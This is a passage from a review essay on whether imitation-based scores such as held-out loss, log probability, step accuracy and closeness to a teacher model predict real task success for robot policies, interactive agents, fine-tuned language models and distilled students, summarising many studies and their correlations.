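The checkpoint chosen by validation loss on held-out demonstrations fell short of the best one by 24% of the range in task success between the worst and best checkpoints, compared with 8% for *RACE*. But the intervals for the two methods' correlations with task success overlap, and validation loss's average correlation of 0.52 hides wide variation between tasks. On six of the eight tasks, its correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 and averaged 0.91, against 0.87 for *RACE*. On the other two, the correlations were negative, at −0.40 for making coffee and −0.89 for sorting cans, meaning that validation loss tended to favor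 worse checkpoints. With clean demonstrations, the main benefit of *RACE* is therefore that it avoids these occasional severe failures, which a team can't predict without running the robot.

The difference was larger when the recordings came from a policy. Validation loss then became useless or misleading, while the new score barely changed. The *RACE* results for the runs without added noise call for caution because the paper lists identical values for can sorting and drawer cleanup, which looks like a copying error.

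The score also depends on settings, such as the percentile and the number of similar moments. The average correlation over all three sources was 0.80 when the settings were chosen for each task and 0.69 when every task used the same settings. A team with a new task has no success rates to tune against, so 0.69 is probably the more realistic figure. It is still far better than the correlation for validation loss, which averages about zero over the same sources.

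In a further experiment, the team added noise to one policy's actions, either lightly throughout or heavily at the critical moment when the robot aligns a lid with a box. Mean squared error changed by about 2.5% in both cases. Light noise lowered success by 4 points and the *RACE* score by 1.4%, while heavy noise at the critical moment lowered success by 40 points and the score by 53%. Tests on four tasks suggest that the score's tolerances matter more than its running product. Removing the tolerances lowered the correlation from 0.76 to 0.31, while replacing the product with a plain average lowered it to 0.63.

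The team ran 1,800 attempts on real robots, using two types of policy and settings chosen for each task. For a diffusion policy, validation loss ranked the checkpoints in roughly the reverse of the correct order, while the *RACE* score ranked them well on all three tasks. For π0.5, validation loss was moderately useful, but the *RACE* score did better. The team suspects that π0.5's earlier training on large datasets makes its loss a better guide to real improvement.

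*RACE* still uses only recorded situations, so it can't show whether a policy would recover from its own mistakes. In these robot trials it also left out the command that opens and closes the gripper, so a policy could mistime its grasp without lowering its score. It would probably miss much of Cowling's starting problem, because a policy that freezes only when the arm is at rest matches the demonstrator's actions on most of the opening frames.

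## Interactive agents: log probability compared with human judgement

Many things people ask for have no clear outcome, unlike putting a ball in a basket. Between 2020 and 2022, a team at DeepMind trained agents to carry out people's typed requests in a simulated house. The team began with imitation, tried several quick ways of scoring the agents, had people judge them live, and finally trained them on human feedback. The team's published work appears to be the fullest account of all these stages for one line of agents.

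### The simulated house

Each session has two players: a setter, who types an instruction or a question, and a solver, who walks around the house, moves objects and types answers. The software gives the setter a general prompt, such as to ask the other player to lift something, and the setter improvises the details to keep the requests varied. One setter told the solver to knock a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near a clock.

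The team recorded pairs of people in these roles and trained agents to copy them. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues collected 610,608 short episodes in an early version of the environment, the Playroom. For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the team built a larger house, the Playhouse, and recorded nearly three years of play in five-minute episodes. Log probability gives a null action the same weight as a grasp, which matters a lot because players were idle 69% of the time on average.

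The 2020 paper explains why the team began with imitation and left human feedback for later. A person judging an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts gives the same verdict almost every time, so each verdict provides at most about 0.01 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when the agent succeeds half the time. Human feedback is therefore far more informative once the imitation agent is fairly good.

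### Better agents with worse log probability

Log probability here is held-out loss with the sign flipped, so higher is better.

In 2020, the team compared agents with different training. Some also practised in the Playroom while a second network tried to tell their behaviour from a human's, and they earned reward when it couldn't. People then watched videos of each agent as solver and marked whether it had done what the setter asked:

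| Training | Success according to human raters |
| --- | --- |
| Behavioural cloning | 20% |
| Cloning plus extra tasks, such as matching images to instructions | 37% |
| The same, plus practice | 47% |
| The same, with recorded human instructions in some of the practice | 57% |

Raters preferred the two agents that practised, although both had worse log probability than the two that didn't. Practice can teach an agent to recover from its own mistakes, which log probability doesn't measure. When people gave the best agent live instructions, it succeeded 59% of the time, so the videos gave a good idea of how well it would do with real users.

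However, this comparison is between training methods. Log probability favours agents trained only by cloning, as action error did in Hussenot and colleagues' experiments, but it could still rank the checkpoints of a single cloning run correctly. The team didn't use it for that either, and picked both the random seed and the stopping point by success on scripted tasks.

### Stopping at the lowest loss

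The 2021 paper tests checkpoint selection more directly. The team trained agents with 5 million to 121 million parameters, using between a sixteenth and all of the recordings. They trained each agent for 5 billion steps, by which time its success on scripted tasks had levelled off. Human evaluators found the agents worse at the earlier point of lowest validation loss than at the end of training, "without exception".

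One likely reason is that the total loss combines several parts. Late in training, the held-out loss for language and the loss for matching images to instructions were rising, while the loss for movement was roughly flat. The total can therefore reach its minimum while the agent is still getting better at acting. The comparison shows that the lowest-loss checkpoint wasn't the best one, but it covers only two stopping points per run, so it doesn't show which checkpoint was.

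The paper also reports that "drastically overfit models can perform better", and that some changes to an agent's architecture improved its log probability but made its behaviour worse. Validation loss did track the amount of training data, as held-out error did for Cowling's robots. It was much less useful for choosing a model size, because larger agents did better with people but had about the same total validation loss. The main agent, MIA, succeeded in just over 70% of live interactions, which was 75% of the rate for human solvers.

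### Three measures against live judgement

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) reports three rank correlations between quick scores and live human evaluation across a pool of agents. The published p-values are consistent with a pool of about 19 agents, and the approximate intervals below assume that size. The last column estimates how often each measure would put two agents in the right order, assuming normally distributed scores.

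| Measure | Source of the score | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability | recorded human actions | 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.76 | 66% |
| Scripted tasks | a program checks the result | 0.64 | 0.26 to 0.85 | 73% |
| Standardised Test Suite | people mark videos | 0.81 | 0.56 to 0.92 | 81% |

Choosing between two agents by log probability would identify the better one about two-thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. The intervals are wide, so the exact differences between the measures are uncertain, although some of the error is shared because all three correlations come from the same agents.

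The agents also varied widely in quality, and some were deliberately weakened, such as one that couldn't see and one trained on a sixteenth of the data. Agents this easy to reject can raise a correlation, as broken checkpoints can. Many of the better agents had log probabilities close to the highest achievable, so the score mainly helped identify poor ones. The team recommends it as an early warning that an agent will be particularly bad. They also call losses crucial for deciding when to stop training, which is hard to reconcile with their result from the year before.

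Scripted tasks have different weaknesses. A program that expects the answer "blue" will fail an agent that says "cyan" or "sky blue", and corrections to the rule for counting tasks changed scores by up to 30%. But scripted task scores did not correlate significantly with log probability (p = 0.35), so the two probably measure different things. For 19 agents, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23, so the best weighted average of the two would have had a correlation of roughly 0.7 with human judgement and needed no raters. That figure is optimistic because the weights are fitted to the same few agents, but a team that already computes both scores could easily try combining them.

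### How the Standardised Test Suite works

The Standardised Test Suite puts every agent in the same situations and has people judge what it does next:

1. Researchers choose scenarios from recordings of human pairs that the agents didn't train on. The first version had 160, ten in each of 16 categories, such as lifting an object or answering a yes/no question.
2. The software replays the start of a recording and forces the agent to take the same actions as the human solver.
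3. At a set point, often just after the instruction, the agent takes over and acts alone for a fixed time. Ten attempts at each scenario give 1,600 videos per agent.
4. A person watches each video and marks the first moment of success or failure.
5. The agent's score is the share of attempts that succeed.

In one scenario, the setter asks the solver to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. Each movement was purposeful, but a rater could tell at once that the agent had misunderstood the request.

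The suite improves on log probability because the agent acts for itself and people decide whether it succeeded. It still needs human raters, but it takes less than a sixth of the human time that live evaluation does, or about 30 hours per agent, judging by the length of the live sessions. Thirty candidates would take about 900 hours instead of 5,500. With 25% fewer annotators, the team evaluated 5.5 times as many agents per month, and had tested more than 500 by the time of the paper.

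The raters also made mistakes, with an accuracy of close to 90% on a set of reference episodes, averaged over successes and failures. Human players scored only about 73% on the suite, although experts could get close to 100%. When the team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had failed, they attributed 41 to rating mistakes, overly strict rating or ambiguity. In another 25, the player hadn't tried to do the task.

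An overall score can also hide a basic fault that separate scores for each category would reveal. The agent without vision did reasonably well on questions, probably because it could guess common answers, but failed almost completely when it had to act.

The team points out that developers can choose scenarios that make the suite agree better with live evaluation. But measuring the agreement on the same agents used to choose the scenarios will inflate it (the winner's curse), so developers should check it on new agents. The suite also needs a simulator that can restore an exact earlier state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. Because the setter does nothing after the agent takes over, a scenario can't test a real conversation.

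A trained judge might reduce the cost further. In 2020, the team trained a network on human episodes to predict whether a rater would mark an attempt as successful. It was only 62% accurate on the best agent's attempts, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet its predicted success rates explained 92% of the variation in human-rated success rates across agents on instruction-following tasks. Many of its mistakes presumably cancelled out over thousands of attempts, so a judge that is unreliable on single episodes may still rank agents well.

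### Training on human feedback

For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters watched recordings and marked moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. For example, if the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, raters marked picking up the duck as positive and wandering into another room as negative. The team collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. Most of the recordings had a human setter and an agent or human solver. In some recordings, a second person took control when the agent was failing.

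Language-model raters can compare two answers to the same prompt, but two episodes in the house may involve different rooms and requests. The team therefore trained the reward model to compare moments within one episode. It gives each moment a utility U, based on everything up to that point, and predicts

P(later moment is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_later − U_earlier))

If U rises by 2 between two moments, the predicted probability is 88%. Training raises this probability when only positive marks lie between the moments and lowers it when only negative marks do. The team left out pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them.

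The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility, so an agent that makes progress and then undoes it should gain little overall.

The team took a trained imitation agent and trained it further with reinforcement learning while continuing behavioural cloning. The software replayed human setters' recorded instructions while the agent acted freely. The agent could therefore practise without a live person, but it couldn't get answers to questions from a recorded setter.

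On a scripted task of putting one object next to another, imitation stopped helping after about 700,000 updates. Adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. A feedback-trained agent with 71 million parameters also beat a pure imitation agent with 165 million, both on scripted tasks and on a new, harder version of the test suite. In live interactions, the feedback-trained agent succeeded 89% of the time, which the paper gives as 92% of the human rate in some places and 93% in others. The improvement was larger for physical tasks than for questions.

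For one task, building towers, the team ran the whole cycle twice. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a better agent on the feedback, and collected 66,000 more with that agent. After the second round, the agent scored higher than human players.

### What the feedback study left untested

These results show that feedback improved an imitation agent, but not whether the choice of starting agent matters. To test that, researchers would have to put several agents from the same pool, such as the one with the highest log probability and the one with the best test-suite score, through the same feedback stage. No one appears to have published this experiment.

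The closest evidence comes from a comparison of four model sizes, each with its own imitation agent, reward model and reinforcement learning run. Larger agents did better both before and after feedback. But their reward models were also larger, and a larger agent can learn more from feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a better starting point.

Reinforcement learning might remove most of the differences between starting agents, since it taught skills that more imitation did not. But the team describes its reward models as "local", meaning that they are useful only for judging behaviour close to the current agent's, so a poor starting point could limit what an agent learns from feedback. Nobody has checked, probably because it would take so much interaction. The first round of tower building would have taken about 4,600 hours if each episode lasted the usual five minutes,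 and a proper test would need a similar round for every starting agent.

### Later comparisons

Google DeepMind's SIMA project extended this work to commercial video games and kept the Playhouse as one of its test environments. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reports "at most a weak correlation" between log probability and performance beyond the most basic skills, but gives no coefficient. No later study appears to repeat the 2022 comparison between log probability and live human judgement across a pool of agents. The newer agent in *SIMA 2* (2025) is a Gemini model fine-tuned on human play and then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check. The team measures the agent's success with automatic checks or with five human ratings per video.

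Researchers have made similar comparisons for agents that operate phones and websites, using a different imitation metric called step accuracy. This is the share of steps in a recorded demonstration at which the agent chooses the same action as the person. *Android in the Wild* (2023) introduced a version for phones that counts two taps as the same if they land on the same on-screen element, with a generous margin. Human judges still tended to score agents higher than strict matching did, because there is often more than one correct way to do a task.

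*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024) compared this matching score with human verdicts on whole tasks. The Kendall rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of agents the two methods rank in the same order, was 0.667. With four agents, this would mean that one of the six pairs was reversed. The score ranked the larger version of the agent Auto-UI above the smaller one, although the larger version completed clearly fewer tasks. Three automatic judges based on AI models ranked the agents exactly as people did. The demonstrations were also a poor standard, because about 36% of those the team checked had failed at the task.

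For another set of phone agents, *DigiData* (2025) reports a Kendall correlation of 0.72 between step accuracy and human judgement, and calls the rankings "generally not reliable". If there were no ties, step accuracy ordered 86% of pairs of agents as humans did, which is more than the estimate for any of the three Playhouse measures. But these figures depend on how much the agents in each pool differ, so they don't show that step accuracy is a better measure than log probability.

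Step accuracy can also favour models trained on demonstrations. In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), GPT-4 had much lower step accuracy than FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller model fine-tuned for the task. But when a person judged both models' results on live websites, GPT-4 completed four more of the 90 tasks (4.4 percentage points). This is weak evidence that GPT-4 was better, but FLAN-T5-XL clearly no longer had a large lead.

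Step accuracy tracks success on live tasks better in *OpenCUA* (2025), which tests agents that operate a computer. Its offline benchmark of 100 tasks accepts several correct actions at a step. Scores on this benchmark rose clearly with live success when agents had at most 15 steps. With so few steps, agents have little chance to recover from a mistake, so getting each step right matters more than in a longer task.

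## Language models: held-out loss and text overlap compared with human preference

In 2020, one team found that held-out loss tracked human ratings of a chatbot very closely, while another found that text overlap was a poor guide to human ratings of summaries. By 2022, held-out loss also looked unreliable, at least for deciding when to stop fine-tuning. Most of the newer experiments described here judge quality with an answer key or another language model instead of human ratings, so the source of the judgments matters in interpreting each result.

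### Early results with human judges

The strongest evidence for held-out loss comes from Google's chatbot Meena. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked people to mark whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the two rates. Across versions of the model, perplexity explained 93% of the variation in this average. The versions differed considerably in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely.

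Text overlap did much worse. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts. When both summaries came from supervised models, ROUGE agreed with people on about 57% of pairs. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, no better than chance. Averaging over thousands of summaries can compensate for the errors at 57% agreement, but not at 50%.

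The same team also used ROUGE to pick the best of N summaries. As N grew, human-rated quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when a reward model picked the summary.

When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by contractors, the model began overfitting on held-out loss after the first of 16 epochs. Further epochs still raised both the reward-model score and the ratings people gave, so the team chose its final supervised model by reward-model score. They give no numbers for the improvement, so we can't tell how much the extra epochs helped.

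The reward model was a reasonable proxy for human preference. In a separate test, reward models trained on some contractors' rankings predicted the other contractors' preferences 69.6% of the time, nearly as often as the contractors agreed with each other.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) saw a similar pattern with far less data. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model for 15 epochs on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. Perplexity did not help them pick a checkpoint, so they chose one between the 5th and 10th epochs by reading the model's answers to 50 prompts that team members had written.

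People therefore chose the LIMA checkpoint, but the claim about perplexity rests on a chatbot's grades. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the helpfulness of answers from 1 to 6, and its grades rose during training as perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples got worse. The team found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges 78% to 79% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but this check didn't cover GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a weaker model. A chatbot's grades may also reward style. The held-out text was narrow too, because Stack Exchange supplied only 400 of the 1,000 training examples. Perplexity therefore didn't measure how well the model had learned from the rest, which included how-to articles, short stories and the team's own answers.

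### An agent that improves after its loss has bottomed out

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) has much fuller data on the same problem. A small Qwen model learned to answer questions using Wikipedia searches by imitating demonstrations from a much larger Qwen model. The team trained it on 1,000 questions, with one to four demonstrations each, for three, five or seven epochs, and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They measured held-out loss on the teacher's demonstrations for 818 other questions. They measured success by running each checkpoint once on 3,000 further questions and comparing its answers with an answer key.

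Eleven runs have records of both loss and accuracy. In ten of them, loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the most accurate checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have given accuracy 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points below that of the most accurate checkpoint, with a median gap of 3.9. The gap was largest, at 5.2 points or more, in the runs with only one demonstration per question.

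These accuracy gaps are somewhat inflated by the winner's curse, because the team used the same 3,000 questions to find the best checkpoint and to measure its advantage. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so picking the highest of seven equally good checkpoints would produce an apparent gain of at most about 1.2 points. Comparing checkpoints chosen without regard to their scores leads to a similar conclusion to the team's. In all 12 runs for which the paper lists accuracies, the last checkpoint beat the first-epoch one, by 3.9 points on average.

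Stopping very early accounts for most of the drop in accuracy. In the seven-epoch run with one demonstration per question, accuracy was 45.4% after the first epoch and 49.3% after the second, then stayed between 51.1% and 52.1%. Any of the last five checkpoints would have been within one percentage point of the best.

In the paper's second task, a text-based household game, the team scored 16 checkpoints from each of 15 eight-epoch runs by how often they won. The best checkpoints again came late, all between the fifth and eighth epochs. The paper does not compare these results with loss.

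### Loss, accuracy or agreement

Chang and colleagues ask a more practical question: given one finished run and a limited number of validation questions, which rule picks the best checkpoint? They compare three rules with simply keeping the last checkpoint:

- **Loss.** Keep the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss on the reference answers.
- **Accuracy.** Have every checkpoint answer the validation questions, and keep the one that gets the most right.
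- **Agreement.** Have every checkpoint answer the questions, find the most common answer to each, and keep the checkpoint that gives the common answer most often. This doesn't require an answer key.

The main analysis covers 60 runs that trained Qwen, Llama and Mistral models to solve maths problems. Each rule had about 310 validation examples, and the team scored the checkpoint it chose on separate test questions with known answers. They then fixed the whole procedure before training 12 new models on common-sense questions, with 1,024 validation questions for each rule. Finally, they reanalysed 12 of the maths runs with a larger set of 1,024 validation questions. The table shows the difference in test accuracy between each rule's choice and the last checkpoint, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

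| Rule | Maths, 60 runs | Common sense, 12 runs | Maths with more validation questions, 12 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) | −0.10 (−0.97 to +1.36) |
| Accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) | +0.35 (−0.36 to +1.34) |
| Agreement | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) | +0.03 (−0.28 to +0.39) |

In the 60 maths runs, selecting checkpoints by accuracy beat selecting by loss by 0.71 points, and selecting by agreement beat selecting by loss by 0.85. On the common-sense questions, both differences were about a point. But neither rule clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint, which needs no validation data. A paper that compared a new selection rule only with selection by loss could therefore report a real improvement even if the rule were no better than keeping the last checkpoint.

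Increasing the validation data from 32 examples to the full set of about 310 improved the choices made by the two rules that use generated answers, by 0.32 points for the accuracy rule and 0.29 for the agreement rule. Choices based on loss improved by 0.05 points, and the interval included zero. We would expect this if 32 examples are already enough to estimate loss precisely, but loss is the wrong quantity to measure.

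The study also shows how easily a team could overestimate the gain from choosing a checkpoint. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points, which makes the possible gain look large. When Chang and colleagues picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

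I wouldn't generalise "keep the last checkpoint" to other kinds of model, because in Mandlekar and colleagues' robot study the last checkpoint could be far worse than the best one.

### Settings in which loss ranks models well

The best evidence for selecting by loss comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who tested their own practice of doing so. They had GPT-5.5 grade answers from 224 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 test prompts per customer task. They grouped the models by base model, dataset and training method, so models within a group differed only in learning rate and batch size. All had trained for one epoch.

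Lower loss went with better grades in all four combinations of base model and training method. The rank correlation between loss and grade ranged from −0.38 when all of Qwen3-8B's weights were trained to −0.88 when it was trained with LoRA. Under the normal model used earlier for best-of-N selection, the selection gap with 20 candidates would be about 1.2 standard deviations of quality at the weakest correlation and 0.2 at the strongest.

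Some of this success probably comes from easy cases, because the grid includes learning rates far from the best one, and loss is good for identifying badly tuned runs. On two of the four tasks, the fully trained Qwen models had losses within a narrow range, and the correlation among them was close to zero. A comparison of two optimisers (the algorithms that adjust the weights) gave a similar result. Muon reached a slightly lower loss than the standard AdamW on every dataset, by up to 0.012, but GPT-5.5 graded the resulting models about equally.

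O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the judge also isn't independent of the training data, since the reference answers had all passed the same evaluation. Loss on answers of unknown quality might be less useful for choosing checkpoints.

When the same team trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs, held-out loss no longer tracked the grades GPT-5.5 gave. Loss was lowest by about the second epoch in every case and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while the grades held steady or improved through eight epochs. This matches what Ouyang and colleagues found with human raters.

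But O'Neill and colleagues also tested general instruction-following, which the earlier studies of epochs did not, and their results make stopping early look more sensible. Scores on IFEval, a test that a program can check, fell with more epochs in about half the cases. For Qwen3-8B with all its weights trained on a customer-support task, the score fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. A team that looked only at the task grades would see no reason to avoid the eight-epoch model, even though it had lost much of its ability to follow other instructions.

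Choosing by loss gives roughly the right result here, though apparently by coincidence. In one extra run, the team kept the learning rate constant for eight epochs instead of lowering it gradually. The resulting model had a slightly lower loss than the eight-epoch model trained on the usual schedule (0.13 compared with 0.14), but it did worse on the customer's task and scored only 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 for the model on the usual schedule.

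### Choosing data and base models

Held-out loss has tracked model quality better in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of different sizes and several strategies for expanding the training data. Average accuracy on five benchmarks, scored against an answer key, followed a single curve when plotted against validation loss, regardless of model size or strategy. For harder tests such as mathematics and code, where small models score close to zero, the paper instead measures how much probability each model gives to the correct answer. This measure is itself a kind of held-out loss, so the results on the harder tests mostly show that one loss predicts another.

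Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, get better predictions by replacing general web text with worked solutions written by a strong model, and by changing the formula. They run the candidate on each solution and record quantities at every token, such as how uncertain the candidate's prediction is or whether the next token is among its five most probable. Averaging these in different ways, such as by weighting rare tokens more heavily, gives 80 possible scores. All of them are imitation metrics, because they measure closeness to a reference, and they take no longer to compute than loss.

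They tested whether scores computed on small models could predict how 25 collections of pretraining text would rank when used to train much larger models. The true ranking came from training a billion-parameter model on each collection and averaging its accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The best score was the share of tokens in Llama-3.3-70B's reasoning that were among the small model's top five predictions, with common tokens counting more. It put over 85% of the 300 possible pairs of collections in the right order, using about a hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to train one of the billion-parameter models. Testing small models directly on the benchmarks took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to do equally well, because very small models get most questions wrong whatever text they were trained on.

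This is a strong result for similarity, but the team picked the best of 80 scores after seeing how each performed, so anyone who has to pick one beforehand should expect a somewhat weaker result. No single score was best everywhere. The most useful one for comparing finished models from different families gave extra weight to rare tokens.

That second comparison was much harder. It covered 18 reasoning models from six families, again graded with an answer key or, for code, a set of tests. Loss on web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with benchmark performance (with the sign flipped so that higher is better). The best single score, chosen on some benchmarks and tested on others, reached 0.54, and a learned combination of all 80 scores reached 0.81. Fitting the combination requires models whose benchmark results are already known, which a team with a new task may not have.

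Patel and colleagues also compared checkpoints from a single training run, the post-training of OLMo-3-7B-Think. Their chosen scores had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy on five benchmarks. I would give this less weight than the comparison of text collections. If accuracy mostly rises during training, anything that rises steadily will correlate with it, including the number of training steps. Cowling's robot results have the same problem with the number of demonstrations.

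### Why the results differ

It is tempting to conclude that loss works between models and fails within a run, but the results don't divide that way. O'Neill and colleagues found it useful between runs with different learning rates and misleading between runs with different numbers of epochs. Here are the comparisons of loss side by side:

| Study | What differed between the candidates | Judge | Did lower loss go with better output? |
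| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adiwardana and colleagues | versions of one chatbot | people | yes, closely |
| Ouyang and colleagues | epochs | people and a reward model | not after the first epoch |
| Zhou and colleagues | training steps | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with people making the final choice | no, the reverse |
| *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* | epochs | answer key | no |
| Chang and colleagues | copies saved during one run | answer key | the lowest-loss copy was slightly worse than the last in two of three tests |
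| O'Neill and colleagues | learning rate and batch size | GPT-5.5 | yes |
| O'Neill and colleagues | epochs | GPT-5.5 | not after about the second epoch |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | training data and model size | answer key | yes |
| Patel and colleagues | model family | answer key and code tests | only weakly |

Repeated passes over a small dataset account for the clearest failures. The likely reason is confidence. As a model goes over the same answers again, it becomes surer of its predictions in general, including the wrong ones, which can raise its loss even while its answers improve. Using Veličković and colleagues' formula for questions with two possible answers, suppose that four more epochs make a model a little more accurate and much more confident:

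| | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when it gives its most probable answer | 80% | 84% |
| Confidence in that answer | 80% | 98% |
| Accuracy when it samples | 68% | 83% |
| Held-out loss | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The later checkpoint is better regardless of how the software picks the answer, but its loss is 28% higher. Changing the learning rate in a one-epoch run, or adding new training text, doesn't involve this repetition. The candidates then differ mainly in how much they have learned, and a model that has learned more tends to have a lower loss and give better answers.

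Confidence may also explain why selecting by loss lowered the score by 3.9 points for the search agent but only 0.7 for Chang and colleagues' maths models. The agent sampled from its full distribution at every step, so becoming more confident could help it a lot, as the third row of the table suggests. The maths models always gave their most probable answer. The agent also had several steps where it could go wrong. Neither study varied the decoding method, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test by scoring the same checkpoints both ways.

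The top-five measure that worked for choosing pretraining text isn't affected by confidence in the same way, because it depends on whether the reference token ranks near the top, not on how much probability the token gets. It is therefore a natural candidate for choosing among epochs, where loss does worst, although a high score would still only mean that the model can follow someone else's solution.

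Loss is less reliable for comparing models from different families. O'Neill and colleagues found that untuned Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but got worse grades from GPT-5.5. Within each family, lower loss went with better grades on every task. Part of the difference may come from how each family splits text into tokens. A model that has seen more text like the reference will also predict it better without necessarily being better at the task. More careful training or a larger validation set won't fix this, so a team choosing between base models needs to look at the answers.

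## Distilled models: what closeness to the teacher carries over

When all the candidates are students of one teacher, choosing by similarity selects the student closest to that teacher. That student may have learned the teacher's ability or mostly its style, and it can also inherit preferences that appear nowhere in its training text.

### Fidelity and generalisation

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distinguish fidelity, how closely a student matches its teacher's predictions, from generalisation, how well it predicts on new data. They distilled image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, and varied how many extra synthetic images the student trained on. More images always brought the student's predictions closer to the teacher's on test photographs, but the effect on accuracy depended on the teacher.

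When the teacher was a single network of the same design as the student, the student's accuracy fell as fidelity rose. Students with little extra data were more accurate than their teacher, and closer copying removed that advantage because a perfect copy is only as accurate as the original. When the teacher combined three such networks, and so was better than the student, the student's accuracy rose slightly with fidelity.

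Even with a better teacher, the closest student isn't always the best one. In another experiment, the team trained teachers on half of the photographs. Students that copied a teacher on that same half were more accurate than students that copied it on the half it hadn't seen, even though the second group matched the teacher more closely. Among students of combined teachers, however, the closest was always the best calibrated, meaning that its confidence best reflected how often it was right. Developers therefore have more reason to select for closeness if their users rely on the model's probabilities.

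Two models can also agree often when neither has copied the other. A model that is right 95% of the time must agree with any model that is right 75% of the time on at least 70% of questions. If the second model is right only 55% of the time, they can agree on at most 60%. Stanton and colleagues tested for agreement without copying by training other students on a different teacher. Those students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own student did. In such cases, agreement is a rough measure of accuracy that needs no answer key, which is useful for choosing a checkpoint as long as the teacher is usually right.

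Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, looked for the same relationship in language models. They used three methods to distill Qwen and Llama students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 19 tasks. They measured how often a student gave the same final answer as the teacher, and used BLEU to measure how much its written reasoning overlapped with the teacher's.

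| Measure of closeness | Tasks | Rank correlation with student performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same final answer | 6 in maths | −0.63 to −0.09 |
| Same final answer | 8 in common sense | −0.32 to +0.21 |
| Overlap in reasoning | 6 in maths | −0.25 to +0.01 |
| Overlap in reasoning | 5 in instruction following | −0.13 to +0.30 |

Only two of these 25 correlations differed clearly from zero, and both were negative. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that good students depart from their teachers.

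Student size alone could produce the negative correlation between agreement and performance. "Performance" in these tables seems to mean the improvement from distillation, because the paper also reports a correlation of −0.66 between performance and student size in maths, although its larger students scored higher. A large student may agree with the teacher often and have little left to gain. The pool also mixes sizes and distillation methods, so the results don't show which checkpoint of one student to keep.

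The teacher still matters. When the team added heavy noise to a teacher's outputs, the smallest student's maths accuracy fell from 56% to 6%.

### When closeness brings ability with it

The benefit of distillation depends on how much the teacher adds to what is in the training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Tulu 3, a public set of 939,000 instructions and answers. They then trained smaller Llama models on the same data, either by ordinary fine-tuning or by distillation from the large model. With fewer than 80,000 examples, distillation was consistently better, by up to 5 percentage points. With all the data, an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 51.5% on five benchmarks after distillation and 51.6% after ordinary fine-tuning.

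The team then switched to a stronger teacher, trained on larger and more varied data and on human feedback. The same student gained about 4 points, even with the full dataset.

In the first setting, the distillation loss started low and fluctuated without falling further, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the student had little left to absorb. But the teacher averaged 66.4% on the benchmarks, about 15 points above the student. Selecting for a slightly lower loss would therefore be unlikely to find a checkpoint that had closed that gap.

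Acikgoz and colleagues likewise found that a student does better with a teacher whose ability has really improved. Reinforcement learning raised their 14-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy from 42% to 57%, and the student's peak accuracy rose from about 34% to as much as 44%.

Moving closer to a teacher can also reduce ability that the student already has. When the team first improved the student by reinforcement learning, the student began distillation at 38.5% accuracy, less than 4 points behind its teacher, and ended at 28.4%, while its reverse KL to the teacher kept shrinking. Accuracy fell more gradually in students without this preparation, from an average of 33.1% after 40 steps of distillation to 30.4% after 200, over nine runs.

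### Choosing a teacher by closeness

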